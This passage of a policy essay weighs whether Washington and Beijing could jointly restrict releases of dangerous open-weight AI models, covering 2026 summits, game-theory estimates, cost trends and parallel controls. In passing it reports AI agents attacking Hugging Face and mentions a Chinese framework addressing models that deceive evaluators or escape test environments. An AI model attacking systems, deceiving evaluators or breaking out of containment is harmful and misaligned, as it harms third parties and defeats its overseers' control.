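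Other proposals would have the United States compete. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests giving American companies antitrust protection for cooperating on security if they publish capable models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations. This might win back users from Qwen and DeepSeek, but it would not limit what Chinese developers publish. The evaluations could still use the same threshold as an agreement.

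### What the two governments have discussed

China's commerce ministry said the American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg recounts that on 24 September, before meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi said that AI must stay under human control.

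After the summit, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel, but reported no major breakthroughs. As the summit opened, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) complained that what to do about open weights had received surprisingly little attention.

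Bessent went somewhat further in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest the talks have come to addressing open weights. Exchanging methods would help the two governments write a shared threshold, but it would not commit either of them to stopping a release.

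Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

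Reports of the September fact sheet, Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting do not mention open weights as a subject of the talks. Bessent brought up Chinese models afterwards, but as a threat that American companies should defend against by staying ahead. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. That is wrong, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The remark also suggests he saw Chinese releases as a matter for competition more than negotiation.

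The presidents' next chance to raise the subject is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Developers in other countries

An agreement between two governments doesn't bind Mistral in France or a future developer in South Korea or the Gulf. This matters most in the assurance game. If an agreement restrained only two of the five developers in the earlier example, the chance of a release would still be 49%. Withholding stops being worthwhile at 40%, so both governments would have reason to abandon the agreement. If it restrained four, the chance would be 20% and the agreement could hold. With a harm of 50, it could hold in either case.

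Conditions today are closer to the favourable case. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites 2025 data from Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, in the United States and about 15% in China. Many models from other countries are also built on Chinese ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, which received some government funding and which Rakuten launched in March as Japan's largest model. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. If DeepSeek held back a dangerous capability, developers like Rakuten would not inherit it.

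That advantage could disappear if countries respond to an agreement by investing in their own models. Washington and Beijing would do better to bring in France, Japan and others early, while few of them have a frontier developer to protect.

### Cheaper training

Toner objects to permanent denial because any fixed capability gets cheaper to reach. The same objection applies to an agreement between governments. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model costs $500 million today and that the cost falls by two-thirds every year. After four years it would cost about $6 million, which hundreds of organisations could afford.

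*The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that the cost of running a GPT-3.5-level model fell more than 280-fold in about two years. That figure measures the cost of using published weights, not the cost of training a new model. The computing needed for the most advanced training runs has become increasingly concentrated.

An agreement would therefore give defenders more time. If the harm from a capability halves with every six months of defensive work, lengthening the rival's lag from six months to 24 raises the share of harm avoided from 50% to 94%. If halving the harm takes five years, as it may in biology, the share rises from 7% to 24%. Most of the biological harm would still be possible after the lag ends, but an agreement would avoid over three times as much as the existing lag does. These figures ignore leaks and third countries, which would reduce the gain.

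### Beijing's interest in adoption

Xi has publicly committed himself to open models. Besides backing the new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). Chinese officials might reasonably see an American request for restraint as an attempt to stop a strategy that works.

A narrow threshold would leave that strategy almost intact. Japanese companies and the Singaporean government don't adopt Qwen for its ability to write exploits, and Tencent and Moonshot cut back the cyber functions of recent models without any agreement. A broad limit on near-frontier models would disrupt the strategy, so Beijing would want something in return. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests at the September summit. Granting them would be a strange trade for Washington, because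 those controls help keep Chinese models behind.

### Trump's rejection of global rules

In Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the day before, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. Trump's position rules out an international inspectorate while he is in office.

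A bilateral understanding may be achievable. Frudd reports that after the summit Trump told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that he later spoke of "joint guardrails". Trump added that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. A ban on publishing models that help make pathogens would destroy very little value. But Trump's position on AI rules changed several times during the autumn, so his offers and refusals are not a firm guide to what he would sign.

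The rivalry between the United States and China may be a bigger obstacle. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

### Concentration of power

Two governments that decide which models the world may download could also use that power to serve their own interests. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the bigger danger is a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI. Pakistan, a member of China's new AI organisation, warned at the same meeting that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to others. Roytburg notes that extensive testing also suits the few companies that can afford it.

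Company interests distort the argument on both sides. Commey observes that a developer with a closed model profits from restriction whether or not it improves security, while a developer that publishes its model may gain users and leave others to deal with the harm from misuse. OpenAI's support for testing and Moonshot's support for openness are therefore weak evidence of where the threshold should be.

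Countries outside the agreement would want access to whatever it withheld. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restriction without an alternative drives users towards unmonitored systems, whereas subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more of them where auditors can see what they do. But governments would have to trust that this access would last. In June, Washington cut off foreigners' access to two hosted models without notice, and governments that remember this will prefer weights they can keep. An agreement would therefore have to guarantee access to defensive tools in terms that neither Washington nor Beijing could suddenly revoke. Even then, a limit on a few dangerous capabilities would be much easier to defend than one on frontier models in general.

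### Parallel controls without a treaty

The two governments could also adopt matching rules without signing anything. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach to nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. They signed no treaty and agreed to no inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not completing its cuts. Limits on open release would be easier to check because anyone can see a published model.

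China has laid some of the groundwork for an agreement on open release. A national standards committee has issued version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that developers are expected to validate safety during training under the framework, but that it is only guidance. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the standards body has also begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. If Beijing adopts its proposed export catalogue, it could refuse automatic licences to models above a biological threshold.

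The American side has less in place to match this. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, and on 3 December they set deadlines for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights. But the reported milestones cover monitoring how models behave, not whether to publish them, and the accord has no legal force. The administration could ask the companies to add a release threshold, or Congress could set one by law.

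Parallel rules suit the assurance game, where each side mainly needs to see that the other is holding back. Either government could announce that its developers will not publish models above a given biological threshold as long as the other country's developers don't. This would probably fail for harms that grow with every release, because each side would gain by quietly relaxing its own rule. Even for biology, American and Chinese testers would need to measure the threshold in the same way. They could agree on a method in the exchange on testing that Bessent described in November.
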